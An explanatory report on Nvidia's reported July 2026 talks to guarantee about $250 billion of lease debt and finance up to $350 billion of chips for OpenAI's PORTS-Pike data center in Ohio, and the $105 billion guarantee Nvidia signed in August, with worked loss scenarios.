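# Nvidia's reported $350 billion chip-financing talks for OpenAI's Ohio data center

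## Who would build, own and use the Ohio data center?

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was discussing two kinds of support for a data center in southern Ohio that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would lease. One was a guarantee of about $250 billion for the lease and the building debt (the July lease guarantee). The other was separate financing of up to $350 billion for the Nvidia chips inside (the chip financing). In August Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee, capped at $105 billion (the August guarantee), but announced no loan for the chips.

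The July terms came from people the Journal did not name, and Reuters could not immediately verify them. The Straits Times ran the Reuters report as *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The August cap, by contrast, comes from Nvidia's own filing with the US securities regulator, as Fortune (2026) reported.

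### The companies

SB Energy would build, own and run the campus. The company is controlled by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investment group. According to Latitude Media, SB Energy began in 2019 as a developer of renewable power and turned to AI data centers only in 2025. Quartr's summary of the company's filing for a stock market listing gives 8.8 gigawatts of contracted data center capacity and none in operation. The Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, accounts for 8.0 of the 8.8 gigawatts.

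OpenAI is the tenant. In August an OpenAI affiliate signed 17 leases of 20 years each, one for every planned building, according to *SB Energy*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave the term as 10 years, but the companies all give 20, as do SB Energy's lawyers in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI will pay rent as completed capacity becomes available, and plans to fund it from its revenue and from investors (OpenAI, 2026).

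SB Energy's work stops at the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. Its customers bring the servers and chips, Quartr notes. OpenAI therefore has to pay for this equipment on top of the rent, and the chip financing concerned that expense. The Journal described the project as OpenAI's first step toward controlling its own infrastructure instead of renting it from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. OpenAI would still rent the buildings, but it might come to own the equipment inside them.

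Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment at PORTS-Pike, is guaranteeing some of OpenAI's obligations to its landlord, SB Energy, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, as Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17. The August guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia has an option on the remaining 3.75. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*.

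### The governments

The US Department of Energy controls the old uranium enrichment plant at the center of the site and is leasing part of the land to an SB Energy affiliate, according to the department's publication *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026). The local utility, AEP Ohio, is developing $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations, which SB Energy has agreed to pay for.

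The Commerce Department is involved through the site's electricity supply. Under a 2025 trade agreement, Japan pledged up to $550 billion for projects in the United States, and the first batch included a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired plant for this site. Under the process Power Magazine describes, a committee led by the commerce secretary recommends a project, the president selects it, and the US government sets up a company to hold it. Japan then decides whether to provide the money, typically through loans that its state lender, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), makes or supports. The two governments split the cash from the project evenly until Japan has recovered its principal and interest, after which the United States takes 90 percent. In July the Journal also reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was involved in deciding which company got the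 power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had spoken to him as well.

The Japanese money is less settled than the announcements suggest. JBIC disclosed in its May *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026) that it had decided on the funding before any environmental review because the review documents were not yet available. But in November, SB Energy wrote in its listing filing that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on the gas plants' funding, construction, ownership or operation. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes that passage and another in which SB Energy describes the plants as "not yet financed or constructed". Both accounts can be true because the plants would belong to a company that the Commerce Department and a JBIC entity own jointly, and SB Energy would not be the borrower.

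This money is for the power plants. SB Energy wrote in its federal permit notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, that it expected no federal financing for the data center complex. Private investors and lenders would therefore have to pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and whoever finances it would have to pay for the chips.

### The site and the timetable

PORTS-Pike lies on and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, in Pike County, where the US government enriched uranium during the Cold War. The private land next to the federal site covers about 2,700 acres, according to SB Energy's permit notice. The site is attractive partly because it has transmission capacity available. Gaseous diffusion uses a great deal of power, and the high-voltage lines that served the plant had spare capacity after it closed. SB Energy cites this in its filing as one reason for the available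 capacity.

Existing power lines largely determine what gets built first. OpenAI expects about 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly on AEP's existing equipment. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) says a gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 American homes, so the first phase would use about as much power as as many as 600,000 homes. Later phases need new power plants and lines. OpenAI expects construction to end in 2032.

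A developer called Portsmouth Gas DevCo is seeking state approval for a first gas plant of just under 2 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* gives a schedule of construction from early 2027 and operation in stages from the third quarter of 2028. A second plant, of 5 gigawatts, was still at the pre-application stage when Cape Fear Advisors read the docket in mid-November. Satellite images from October 27 to November 10 showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. On November 18, Pike County (2026) was still inviting public comment on draft terms with SB Energy.

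OpenAI makes the whole development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The 2028 date for the first phase looks the most likely to be met, because that phase hardly depends on the gas plants, which the later phases rely on heavily.

### Why some reports give 10 gigawatts and others 8

The U.S. Department of Energy's March announcement of the project, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), described 10 gigawatts of new generation for a "10 GW data center". The July reports used the same number, but in August the companies gave 8 gigawatts.

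The project did not shrink between March, when the planned generation was 10 gigawatts, and August, when it was at least 10 gigawatts. People had started counting a different quantity. The 10-gigawatt figure is the output of the power plants, while the 8-gigawatt figure is the power that reaches the computers, measured in IT gigawatts, which exclude cooling and other overhead. Kirkland & Ellis used both figures, describing a 10 GW data center in which OpenAI takes 8 IT gigawatts.

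Cooling and electrical losses account for some of the difference, and a campus with its own power plants would normally have some spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI said in August what makes up the gap. A much smaller SB Energy building in Austin, Texas, has a similar gap, with 70 megawatts of utility capacity for 50 megawatts of IT capacity, according to the law firm Milbank (2026). The 8-gigawatt figure is the right one for estimating how many chips the Ohio campus could hold and what they would cost, since using 10 gigawatts would inflate both estimates by a quarter.

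### Two layers of cost

The industry calls everything in a data center except the computing equipment "land, power and shell", meaning the site, the electricity supply and the buildings. The other layer is the equipment, which consists of servers, networking gear and, most importantly, GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation).

The buildings and power lines can outlast the 20-year leases, but the chips cannot stay competitive that long. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia says it expects to fit out the same site several times over the 20 years, each time with a new generation of systems, but it doesn't say how long a generation would last. As an illustration only, three or four sets of equipment in 20 years would each last five to seven years.

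The equipment would also take up most of the budget. The Journal put the whole project at more than $500 billion, including chips. Nvidia estimates that a single generation of its systems for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts, about half of the campus, could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is roughly five times the price of the gas plant, and OpenAI would have to pay for new systems again at each upgrade.

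Lenders therefore have to treat the layers differently. A 20-year loan against a building makes sense if the building will still be useful in year 20, but a loan against chips has to be repaid much sooner, before newer models reduce what the old ones can earn. Nvidia argues that its equipment is still good collateral because many other companies could use it if the first customer dropped out.

### Why the tenant needs another company's credit

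SB Energy must pay for each of the 17 buildings well before earning anything from it, since OpenAI owes no rent until capacity is complete. If SB Energy borrows the money, the lender will want to know where the money to repay the loan will come from.

Lenders would rely on rent and collateral for repayment. Under the Ohio leases, OpenAI promises to pay rent for 20 years in return for the use of the building. The leases are "triple-net", meaning that OpenAI also pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep, so most of the rent is left for the owner and its lenders. Collateral is property that a lender may take and sell if the borrower stops paying.

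Developers usually place the lease and the building in a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one set of assets and borrow against them separately from its sponsors. SB Energy has done this, using a different subsidiary as landlord for each of the 17 buildings. If a subsidiary defaults, its lenders can take its building but generally have no claim on the rest of SB Energy. Trouble elsewhere in the company should not affect the building either.

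Both forms of security depend on OpenAI. The rent is valuable only if OpenAI can keep paying it into the late 2040s and beyond. The collateral is a nearly half-gigawatt building in rural Ohio that few other companies could fill. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, which is also when a replacement tenant would be hardest to find.

Lenders judge this risk partly by credit rating, a rating agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investment grade is the upper part of the scale, where cautious lenders consider default unlikely. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little debt rated below investment grade, and lenders who do hold it charge more interest. On a hypothetical $10 billion loan, a stronger borrower paying 5 percent would owe $500 million a year in interest, while a weaker one paying 8 percent would owe $800 million. If neither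 repaid any principal for 20 years, the weaker borrower would pay $6 billion more in interest over that time.

Nvidia says it is stepping in because the leading AI labs may have strong demand and fast-growing revenue and still lack the long contracts and investment-grade financing capacity to secure a site by themselves. A guarantee gets around this problem because a third party promises to pay if the tenant does not. The lender can then rely on the guarantor's finances instead of the tenant's for whatever part of the debt or rent the guarantee covers.

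A developer can still borrow with a low credit rating. SB Energy is paying for the Austin building with high-yield notes, which are bonds rated below investment grade, supported by a long lease to what Milbank calls a "high-quality tenant". But Austin has 50 megawatts of IT capacity, while OpenAI's Ohio leases total 8,024 megawatts, about 160 times as much, and far less money is available for risky bonds than for safe ones. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the Ohio leases require credit support, and SB Energy may terminate them if that support is not in place by the deadlines.

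## What was reported about the $350 billion?

The $350 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal story published on July 26, 2026. The Journal cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", so readers can't tell whether they worked for Nvidia, OpenAI, a lender or the government. The next day, the Straits Times carried a Reuters summary, which reported that Nvidia was discussing "financing OpenAI's chip purchases worth up to US$350 billion".

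Bloomberg also reported the talks. Two weeks later, *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) repeated the main points of that report. Nvidia had been in talks to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the project, according to people who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. Bloomberg's report of the same figure makes a simple error by the Journal less likely. But the same people may have spoken to both, and much of the other coverage retold the Journal's story.

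The Information, a technology news outlet, had already reported the talks over the site on June 9, citing two people with direct knowledge. *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet*, The Decoder's summary of that story, reports that Nvidia would guarantee both the lease and the project financing, but does not mention money for chips. The chip financing may have been a new idea in July, or The Information's sources may not have mentioned it.

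Reuters asked Nvidia, OpenAI and the Commerce Department for comment outside regular business hours, and none responded. On Monday, July 27, OpenAI and Nvidia representatives had no immediate comment for Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Neither outlet reported a denial or a formal refusal to comment.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* reported that the parties had not settled terms and that the arrangement could still collapse. Several outlets described the talks as "advanced", but the Journal used that word for OpenAI's negotiations to lease the site. Reuters' summary describes Nvidia only as "discussing" the chip financing.

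### Differences in wording

Reuters reported "up to" $350 billion, which makes the figure a ceiling. Bloomberg's August article gives a flat $350 billion, and Techstrong.it wrote that the chip purchases could total "about" that much. For the July lease guarantee, it was Bloomberg that gave a ceiling, "as much as" $250 billion, while Reuters wrote "roughly" $250 billion. These differences are too small and too inconsistent to suggest that the outlets had different information. Since Reuters was summarizing the Journal directly, "up to" is the safest wording.

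"Financing OpenAI's chip purchases worth up to $350 billion" could mean that Nvidia would finance the whole bill, or that the bill might reach $350 billion and Nvidia would finance some of it. Bloomberg's wording, "finance $350 billion of OpenAI's purchases", fits the first reading better. If the second is right, the amount at risk could be much smaller. For example, a buyer who paid a fifth of a $350 billion bill upfront would need $280 billion of financing.

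Reuters and Bloomberg both used "finance" for the chips and "guarantee" or "backstop" for the buildings. A guarantor may never pay anything, while a company that finances a purchase usually lends the money, leases out the goods or lets the customer pay later. The wording therefore suggests that Nvidia would be more directly involved in paying for the chips than for the buildings. But companies and journalists also use "financing" loosely, for any help in raising money, including a guarantee.

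Second-hand accounts blurred the distinction further with descriptions that don't match what the Journal reported. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described the July lease guarantee as support for a single $250 billion loan. One version of the headline on Udinmwen's *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (2026) described the $250 billion as money Nvidia would "invest", which would mean buying a stake.

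Outlets also differed on whether there was one deal or two. Axios and GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* called the chip financing "a separate deal", and Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia was discussing it "separately". TechRadar advertised Udinmwen's article with the phrase "an enormous financing package". Two agreements can belong to one package if the parties negotiate them together or make one conditional on the other. Reuters' summary does not make clear whether Nvidia would have signed either agreement without the other.

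### What the reports left out

The July coverage gave an amount, a buyer, a seller and a site. It did not specify:

- whether Nvidia would make a loan, lease out the chips or guarantee someone else's loan
- whose money it would be, if not Nvidia's own
- the interest rate and the time OpenAI would have to repay
- the collateral, and whether a lender could claim anything besides the chips
- who would own the chips during and after the financing
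- when Nvidia would deliver them
- which generation of chips OpenAI would buy

Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) says OpenAI would control the equipment at the site. That rules out an ordinary cloud contract, in which the customer rents computing from a company that runs the machines. It doesn't settle who would own the chips, because a company normally controls its equipment whether it owns or leases it.

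The first phase is due in 2028 and the last in 2032, so most of the chips would probably arrive over about five years. Spread evenly, $350 billion would come to $70 billion a year, but actual orders would be much less regular because they would follow the completion of buildings.

The same timetable makes it unlikely that OpenAI would fill the campus with the chips on sale in July 2026. SiliconANGLE described OpenAI's choice of chips as unclear, but inferred that it would probably use later models. It listed Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia planned for the second half of 2027, and Feynman, planned for 2028. A campus built over several years could well hold more than one generation.

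In October 2025, TipRanks described an existing leasing deal, also worth $350 billion, under which Nvidia would supply OpenAI with up to five million chips. The matching figure isn't enough to conclude that the Ohio talks concerned the same deal, or that they concerned a lease. TipRanks linked those chips to OpenAI's data center projects across the United States, and Reuters' summary of the July story doesn't mention the earlier deal. The match could be a coincidence, or both figures could come from a similar estimate of what a very large set of Nvidia chips costs.

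News in August supplied few of the missing details. On August 10 Nvidia announced that six financial firms, including BlackRock, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, would help raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. According to Brush and colleagues, special-purpose vehicles would borrow against computing equipment and lease it to Nvidia's customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that all the money would come from third parties, and wrote that Nvidia might support "up to 25%" of an opportunity. If OpenAI used this program in Ohio, outside investors would provide most or all of the money, and a special-purpose vehicle would own the chips and lease them to OpenAI. But Brush and colleagues treat the program and the Ohio talks as separate, and do not say that the program would pay for OpenAI's chips there.

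The contract signed a week later made Nvidia the site's only chip supplier, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* describes Nvidia's credit support as covering the land, power and shell. In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, Hong (2026) traced the shrinking guarantee, including an August 14 Journal report that put it at "less than $120 billion", but gave no new figure for the chip financing.

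### Do the totals add up?

The July lease guarantee and the chip financing together come to as much as $600 billion, but the Journal put the whole project, including chips, at more than $500 billion.

These figures are consistent, because "more than $500 billion" is a minimum and "up to $350 billion" is a maximum. A project with $250 billion of buildings and $300 billion of chips, for example, would cost $550 billion and fit every number in the Journal's account. The Information also gave a minimum, estimating that the campus would cost "at least" $500 billion to build, based on current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs.

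The figures conflict when "more than" is left out, as it was in Bloomberg's reference to a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt data center hub". If the total is exactly $500 billion and the chips cost $350 billion, only $150 billion remains for land, power and shell. Nvidia would then have been discussing a $250 billion guarantee for items that cost $150 billion. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a $100 billion gap.

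Interest could explain the difference. The Information's figure was a construction cost, whereas the July guarantee covered a lease as well as debt. Rent over 20 years has to cover the cost of the buildings, interest, and the landlord's profit. For example, if SB Energy borrowed $150 billion at 6 percent and repaid it in equal annual installments over 20 years, it would pay about $13.1 billion a year, or $262 billion in total. At 5 percent, the total would be about $241 billion. A guarantee of roughly $250 billion could therefore cover buildings that cost only $150 billion.

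The result is close to $250 billion, but this is not proof, because the interest rates and the construction cost are assumptions. The August guarantee offers some indirect support, since according to Hong it covers certain lease and power payments and part of the value of the completed infrastructure. But the July reports did not explain how the $250 billion was calculated, and CNBC's account, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, suggests otherwise. In that account, the $250 billion covered the lease and certain construction costs, and adding the chips could more than double the price to over $500 billion. If so, the buildings cost about $250 billion and the chips at least that much.

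The two estimates may also have counted different chips. The Information used current prices, but most of the purchases would come years later, when a new generation might cost more per rack. The $350 billion might also have included replacements for the first chips to wear out or become outdated. The July coverage neither supports nor rules out either possibility.

Hong reports that Nvidia's investor materials put expected total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of infrastructure, which allows a rough check of the reported totals. For the 10 gigawatts in the July reports, spending would be $500 billion to $600 billion, which is consistent with both totals. But if Nvidia meant IT gigawatts, the right multiplier is 8, and the range falls to between $400 billion and $480 billion, below the Journal's minimum. The reported totals are therefore plausible in size, but this check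 can't establish whether $500 billion or $600 billion is correct.

The simplest and best-supported explanation is therefore that the reports combined a minimum figure for the project with a maximum figure for the chips. Another plausible reason is that the guarantee includes interest. Either way, $600 billion is a poor estimate of the project's cost, because it adds a limit on possible guarantee payments to a limit on purchases.

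### Why Nvidia would not have paid either sum at once

Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's cash and marketable securities at $62.6 billion in late January 2026, less than a fifth of the $350 billion chip financing and about a quarter of the July lease guarantee.

Under a guarantee, Nvidia would have needed the money only after a default. Its existing guarantees of its partners' leases show that the expected cost can be far below the headline amount. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia could have owed at most $3.5 billion on all of them, an amount that shrinks as the partners pay their rent. A third party held $712 million in escrow to cover possible losses, and Nvidia described the guarantees' fair value as immaterial.

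A $250 billion promise would be about 71 times as large and depend on one tenant, so Nvidia could hardly treat it as immaterial. The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* pointed out that a guarantee of this size behaves like debt on Nvidia's balance sheet even if OpenAI never misses a payment, and could limit Nvidia's financial flexibility.

The chip financing would also have grown in stages as the buildings opened. The first phase, at 800 megawatts, is 8 to 10 percent of the campus, depending on whether the total is 10 gigawatts or 8. Its proportional share of the $350 billion would be $28 billion to $35 billion.

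Even then, the cash Nvidia needed would depend on the form of the deal. If Nvidia lent OpenAI the money, it would come straight back as payment for the chips. If Nvidia delivered the chips and let OpenAI pay later, it would need to cover only their production cost until then. Axios put Nvidia's profit margin at 75 percent. If that is the gross margin, meaning the share of sales left after production costs, $350 billion worth of chips would cost Nvidia about $88 billion to produce, spread over several years. If outside investors lent the money, Nvidia could receive the full price on delivery.

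## How did the chip financing and the lease guarantee fit together?

The July lease guarantee would have helped SB Energy borrow for the buildings, and the chip financing would have helped OpenAI fill them with chips. Even if Nvidia negotiated the two separately, the buildings and the chips would have been of little use without each other. Under both arrangements, Nvidia would have depended on OpenAI to keep paying.

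### The money for the buildings

Under the July proposal, lenders would have financed construction, SB Energy would have owned the finished buildings, and OpenAI would have rented them. SB Energy would have used the rent to repay the lenders. Nvidia would have had to pay only if the rent or loan payments stopped.

Accounts differ on who would have borrowed. The Next Web wrote that the guarantee would let OpenAI borrow against the campus. But the Journal, in a passage Axios quoted, expected the developer to raise the debt, and Reuters' summary of The Information's June story described a guarantee for "OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing". SB Energy, or special-purpose vehicles under it, is therefore more likely to have been the borrower.

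Guaranteeing both the lease and the construction loan would protect lenders before and after a building opens. During construction OpenAI owes no rent, so the lenders' main worry is that SB Energy will run late or over budget. Once the building is open, the two guarantees largely overlap. If Nvidia covered OpenAI's missing rent, SB Energy could use that money to repay its lenders, who would not need to claim it from Nvidia again under the loan guarantee.

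It is unclear whether Nvidia would also have had to pay if SB Energy failed to finish a building through no fault of OpenAI's. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026), the companies had not disclosed what would trigger a payment, how long the guarantee would last, what Nvidia would earn for it or the most Nvidia could lose. Nvidia's older guarantees are narrower. In its report for the quarter ended July 26, Nvidia (2026) describes them as covering its partners' lease obligations if they default.

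SB Energy would have been able to rely on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI lacks an investment-grade rating, partly because it has not yet made a profit (Quartz, 2026). Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compared Nvidia to a parent who cosigns the lease on a first apartment.

Nvidia's bonds give a rough idea of the interest rate SB Energy would have paid with the guarantee. In June 2026, Nvidia borrowed $3 billion for 20 years at an effective rate of 5.61 percent. SB Energy would probably have paid somewhat more, because collecting from a guarantor can be slower and less certain than collecting from the borrower.

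### The money for the chips

The July lease guarantee would not have covered the chips, The Straits Times and Quartz reported. A lender who financed the chips would have had no claim on the guarantee, so OpenAI needed another way to pay for them.

In the simplest version of the chip financing, Nvidia would lend OpenAI the purchase price. OpenAI would own the chips and repay the loan in installments, and Nvidia could take the chips back if the payments stopped. But the company that uses the chips doesn't have to be the one that buys them. Tom's Hardware describes a plan for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in which a special-purpose vehicle would take on about $12 billion of debt, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Under a similar deal in Ohio, OpenAI would have paid one rent for the buildings and another for the chips.

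The table compares the two July arrangements. The chip column assumes a direct loan from Nvidia, which is only one possibility.

| | July lease guarantee | Chip financing as a direct loan |
|---|---|---|
| Reported amount | About $250 billion | Up to $350 billion |
| What it supports | The lease and construction debt | Purchases of Nvidia chips |
| Borrower | Probably SB Energy | OpenAI |
| Lender | Outside lenders | Nvidia |
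| Owner of the asset | SB Energy | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI pays | Rent for 20 years | Installments, probably for a few years |
| When Nvidia provides money or credit | After a default | When OpenAI buys the chips |
| How Nvidia limits its loss | Finding new tenants | Selling or leasing out the chips |

Since Nvidia might never pay anything under the guarantee, eWeek advised against describing the two amounts as a $600 billion investment. The same caution applies to Nvidia's other deals. According to Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026), Bloomberg counted more than $750 billion of proposed partnerships and financing arrangements involving Nvidia, but only part of that would be Nvidia's own capital at risk.

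### Why each needed the other

If OpenAI leased a finished building but could not afford the chips to equip it, it would owe rent on a site that earned nothing. Nvidia would then be more likely to have to pay under its lease guarantee. This would have given Nvidia a reason to help pay for the chips, beyond the profit on selling them.

Chips without a powered building would be at least as bad. OpenAI would owe installments on chips that sat in storage and lost value as newer models came out. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI borrowed $35 billion over five years to equip the first 800 megawatts, and the power arrived a year late. It would owe $7 billion of principal that year, plus interest, for chips it could not switch on. The risk would be greater in the later phases, which depend on new gas plants and transmission lines.

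Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centers to put the products in or the capital to buy them. The July lease guarantee addressed the shortage of data centers, and the chip financing addressed the shortage of capital.

But OpenAI could have bought the chips with its own cash or money borrowed from someone other than Nvidia, and the buildings would have been just as useful. The lease guarantee and the chip financing therefore depended on each other less than the buildings and the chips did.

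### Long leases and short-lived chips

Buildings and power contracts last for decades, while companies usually finance chips over about three to five years. Nvidia's risk from the chip financing would therefore have fallen much faster than its risk from the lease guarantee. If OpenAI repaid a five-year chip loan in equal installments, it would have repaid 40 percent of the principal after two years and all of it after five. After five years of a 20-year lease with level rent, three-quarters of the rent would still be left to pay.

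The annual payments would also differ. Spread evenly, $250 billion over 20 years is $12.5 billion a year, while $350 billion over five years is $70 billion a year before interest. If all the buildings were operating and OpenAI ran short of money, it would probably struggle with the chip payments first.

The shorter chip loan could carry at least as much long-term risk as the lease guarantee, because OpenAI would need new chips when the old ones fell behind and would have to raise money for each new set while still paying rent. The risk of a 20-year guarantee would depend partly on these later chips, which nobody had yet agreed to finance, as far as the July reports show.

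Nvidia has little experience with promises of this length. Its older lease guarantees shrink over five to seven years, and its commitments to rent computing from smaller cloud companies typically last six years.

### Why both could go wrong together

OpenAI would have owed both the rent and the chip payments, so its insolvency would probably have stopped both. Missing only the chip payments could also have led it to miss rent, because the lender could take the chips and leave OpenAI with no computing to sell from the site. Lenders often add a cross-default clause, which treats a default on one contract as a default on another. No such clause appeared in the July coverage, but the two debts would have been closely linked even without one.

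The larger problem is how much Nvidia could recover after a default, since a default would be most likely in a weak market. According to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), no purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts has ever come up for re-letting, so no past deal shows what a new tenant would pay. The article is about the August guarantee, but the problem would have been larger under the July proposals because they also included the chips.

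A forced sale of the chips could itself push prices down. Nvidia estimates one generation of its systems for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts would contain about 1.5 million GPUs. At the same density, the full 8 IT gigawatts would hold about 2.8 million. Buyers would know the seller was in a hurry. Each used chip they bought might also replace a new one that Nvidia could have sold them.

NVIDIA's argument that other companies could use its equipment is good if OpenAI fails for its own reasons, such as losing customers to a rival. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken to the commerce secretary about the Ohio project by July, so there was demand for it at the time. The argument is much weaker in a general AI slump, when those companies would probably cut their own spending. A slump is also a likely cause of an OpenAI default, because OpenAI plans to pay its rent partly with investors' money,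 which would then be harder to raise.

Hoffman compared Nvidia with AIG, the insurer that backed risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurance works well when claims arrive at different times, but AIG's losses arrived together because they all depended on the housing market. Nvidia has a much more profitable main business than AIG did, but its exposure in Ohio would have been even more concentrated because it depended on one tenant. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Quartz, and a default by OpenAI could wipe out much of that stake.

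Credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds pay out if Nvidia defaults. After the July reports, their price had its largest intraday rise since active trading began the previous November, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Axios. The rise shows that bond investors were more worried about the risk than before, though they may still have thought a default was unlikely.

### An invented default

This example uses the two reported maximum amounts, but everything else in it is invented. It assumes the whole campus opens at once and leaves out interest.

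Suppose Nvidia lends OpenAI $350 billion for chips, and OpenAI repays $70 billion a year. After two years, OpenAI stops paying, with $210 billion still owed. Nvidia takes the chips and sells them for $140 billion, which is 40 percent of their original price. It loses $70 billion on the loan.

OpenAI also stops paying rent. For simplicity, suppose the lease obligations Nvidia guaranteed still total $250 billion. New tenants agree to pay 80 percent of that, or $200 billion, and Nvidia owes the remaining $50 billion, which brings its combined loss to $120 billion.

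Nvidia's operations produced $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July 26, 2026, so the combined loss would equal about ten months of cash flow at that rate. But Nvidia might not have to pay it all at once. The loss on the chips would come as soon as it sold them. If Nvidia covered the missing rent as each payment came due, the $50 billion would be spread over the remaining 18 years, at about $2.8 billion a year.

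The two losses also differ because Nvidia still makes a gross profit on the chips. Its gross margin is 75 percent, according to its quarterly report, so the chips would have cost about $88 billion to produce. In the example, Nvidia collects $140 billion from OpenAI and $140 billion from selling the used chips. That total is $70 billion less than the price it expected, but far more than the production cost. Nvidia has no such profit on the lease to offset the $50 billion it loses there.

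If demand for computing stayed strong, Nvidia might sell the chips for the full $210 billion and find tenants willing to pay all the rent. It would then lose nothing on either arrangement. The resale price and the new rent would probably rise or fall together because both depend on demand for AI computing.

### If outside lenders carried the chip loan

Now suppose outside lenders provide the $350 billion. Nvidia receives the full price when it delivers the chips, and the lenders take the $70 billion loss. They lose money they lent, with no profit from the chip sale to offset it. Nvidia loses only the $50 billion on the lease.

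Nvidia could lose more if it had promised the lenders some support. The outside financing program it announced in August allows for this. Nvidia's quarterly report mentions optional "residual-value support", a promise to pay part of the shortfall if the equipment is worth less than an agreed amount.

Jensen Huang wrote that Nvidia might support up to 25 percent of an opportunity, which could mean different things. If Nvidia agreed to bear a quarter of any loss on the chips, it would pay $17.5 billion of the $70 billion loss in this example. If it agreed to cover the first losses, up to a quarter of the original loan, its limit would be $87.5 billion and it would bear the entire loss.

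| Who provides the chip loan (invented example) | Nvidia's loss on the chips | Nvidia's loss on the lease | Nvidia's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $70 billion | $50 billion | $120 billion |
| Outside lenders, with no support from Nvidia | None | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Outside lenders, with Nvidia bearing a quarter of any loss | $17.5 billion | $50 billion | $67.5 billion |
| Outside lenders, with Nvidia covering the first losses | $70 billion | $50 billion | $120 billion |

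If outside lenders financed the chips, Nvidia might also lose more on the lease guarantee. If Nvidia held the chip loan, it could leave the chips in place and offer a new tenant a working data center. Lenders with no stake in the buildings would have less reason to wait and might remove the chips to sell them elsewhere. A new tenant would then have to equip the site itself and might offer less rent. If new tenants covered 60 percent of the lease obligations instead of 80 percent, Nvidia's loss on the guarantee would double to $100 billion.

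## What did Nvidia sign in August 2026, and did it cover the chips?

On August 17, 2026, Nvidia signed guarantees for about half of PORTS-Pike, with a combined cap of $105 billion. The guarantees support the buildings and their power supply but do not cover the chips, and Nvidia announced no loan for those. The contract does allow Nvidia to keep its own equipment on the site and to repossess it, which would be useful if Nvidia later leased chips to OpenAI.

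### How $250 billion became $105 billion

Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent after the July report of a $250 billion guarantee, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026). On August 14 the Journal reported that Nvidia would back only half of the site at first and decide about the rest later. The Journal said Nvidia made the change to address investors' concerns about its own risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

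Most of the $145 billion cut comes from covering less of the campus. The first 4.25 IT gigawatts are about 53 percent of the planned 8, and 53 percent of $250 billion is about $133 billion. Covering less capacity therefore explains about $117 billion of the cut. The other $28 billion comes from guaranteeing less per IT gigawatt, about $25 billion instead of $31 billion. The July figure was approximate, so rounding could account for some of that $28 billion.

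Nvidia could reverse much of the cut. It has an option, which it can exercise in phases and at its sole discretion, to support the remaining 3.75 IT gigawatts. As an illustration, the same rate per gigawatt would put the extra guarantees at about $93 billion and the total at $198 billion. The contract allows the limit to rise if Nvidia signs guarantees for more buildings, but Nvidia left the schedule of amounts out of the public version.

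| | July lease guarantee, as reported | August guarantee, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | About $250 billion | $105 billion |
| Capacity | The whole campus | The first 4.25 IT gigawatts, with an option on 3.75 more |
| What it supports | The lease and construction debt | A minimum value for the leased sites, including power and transmission costs |
| When it takes effect | Not reported | When each lease begins |
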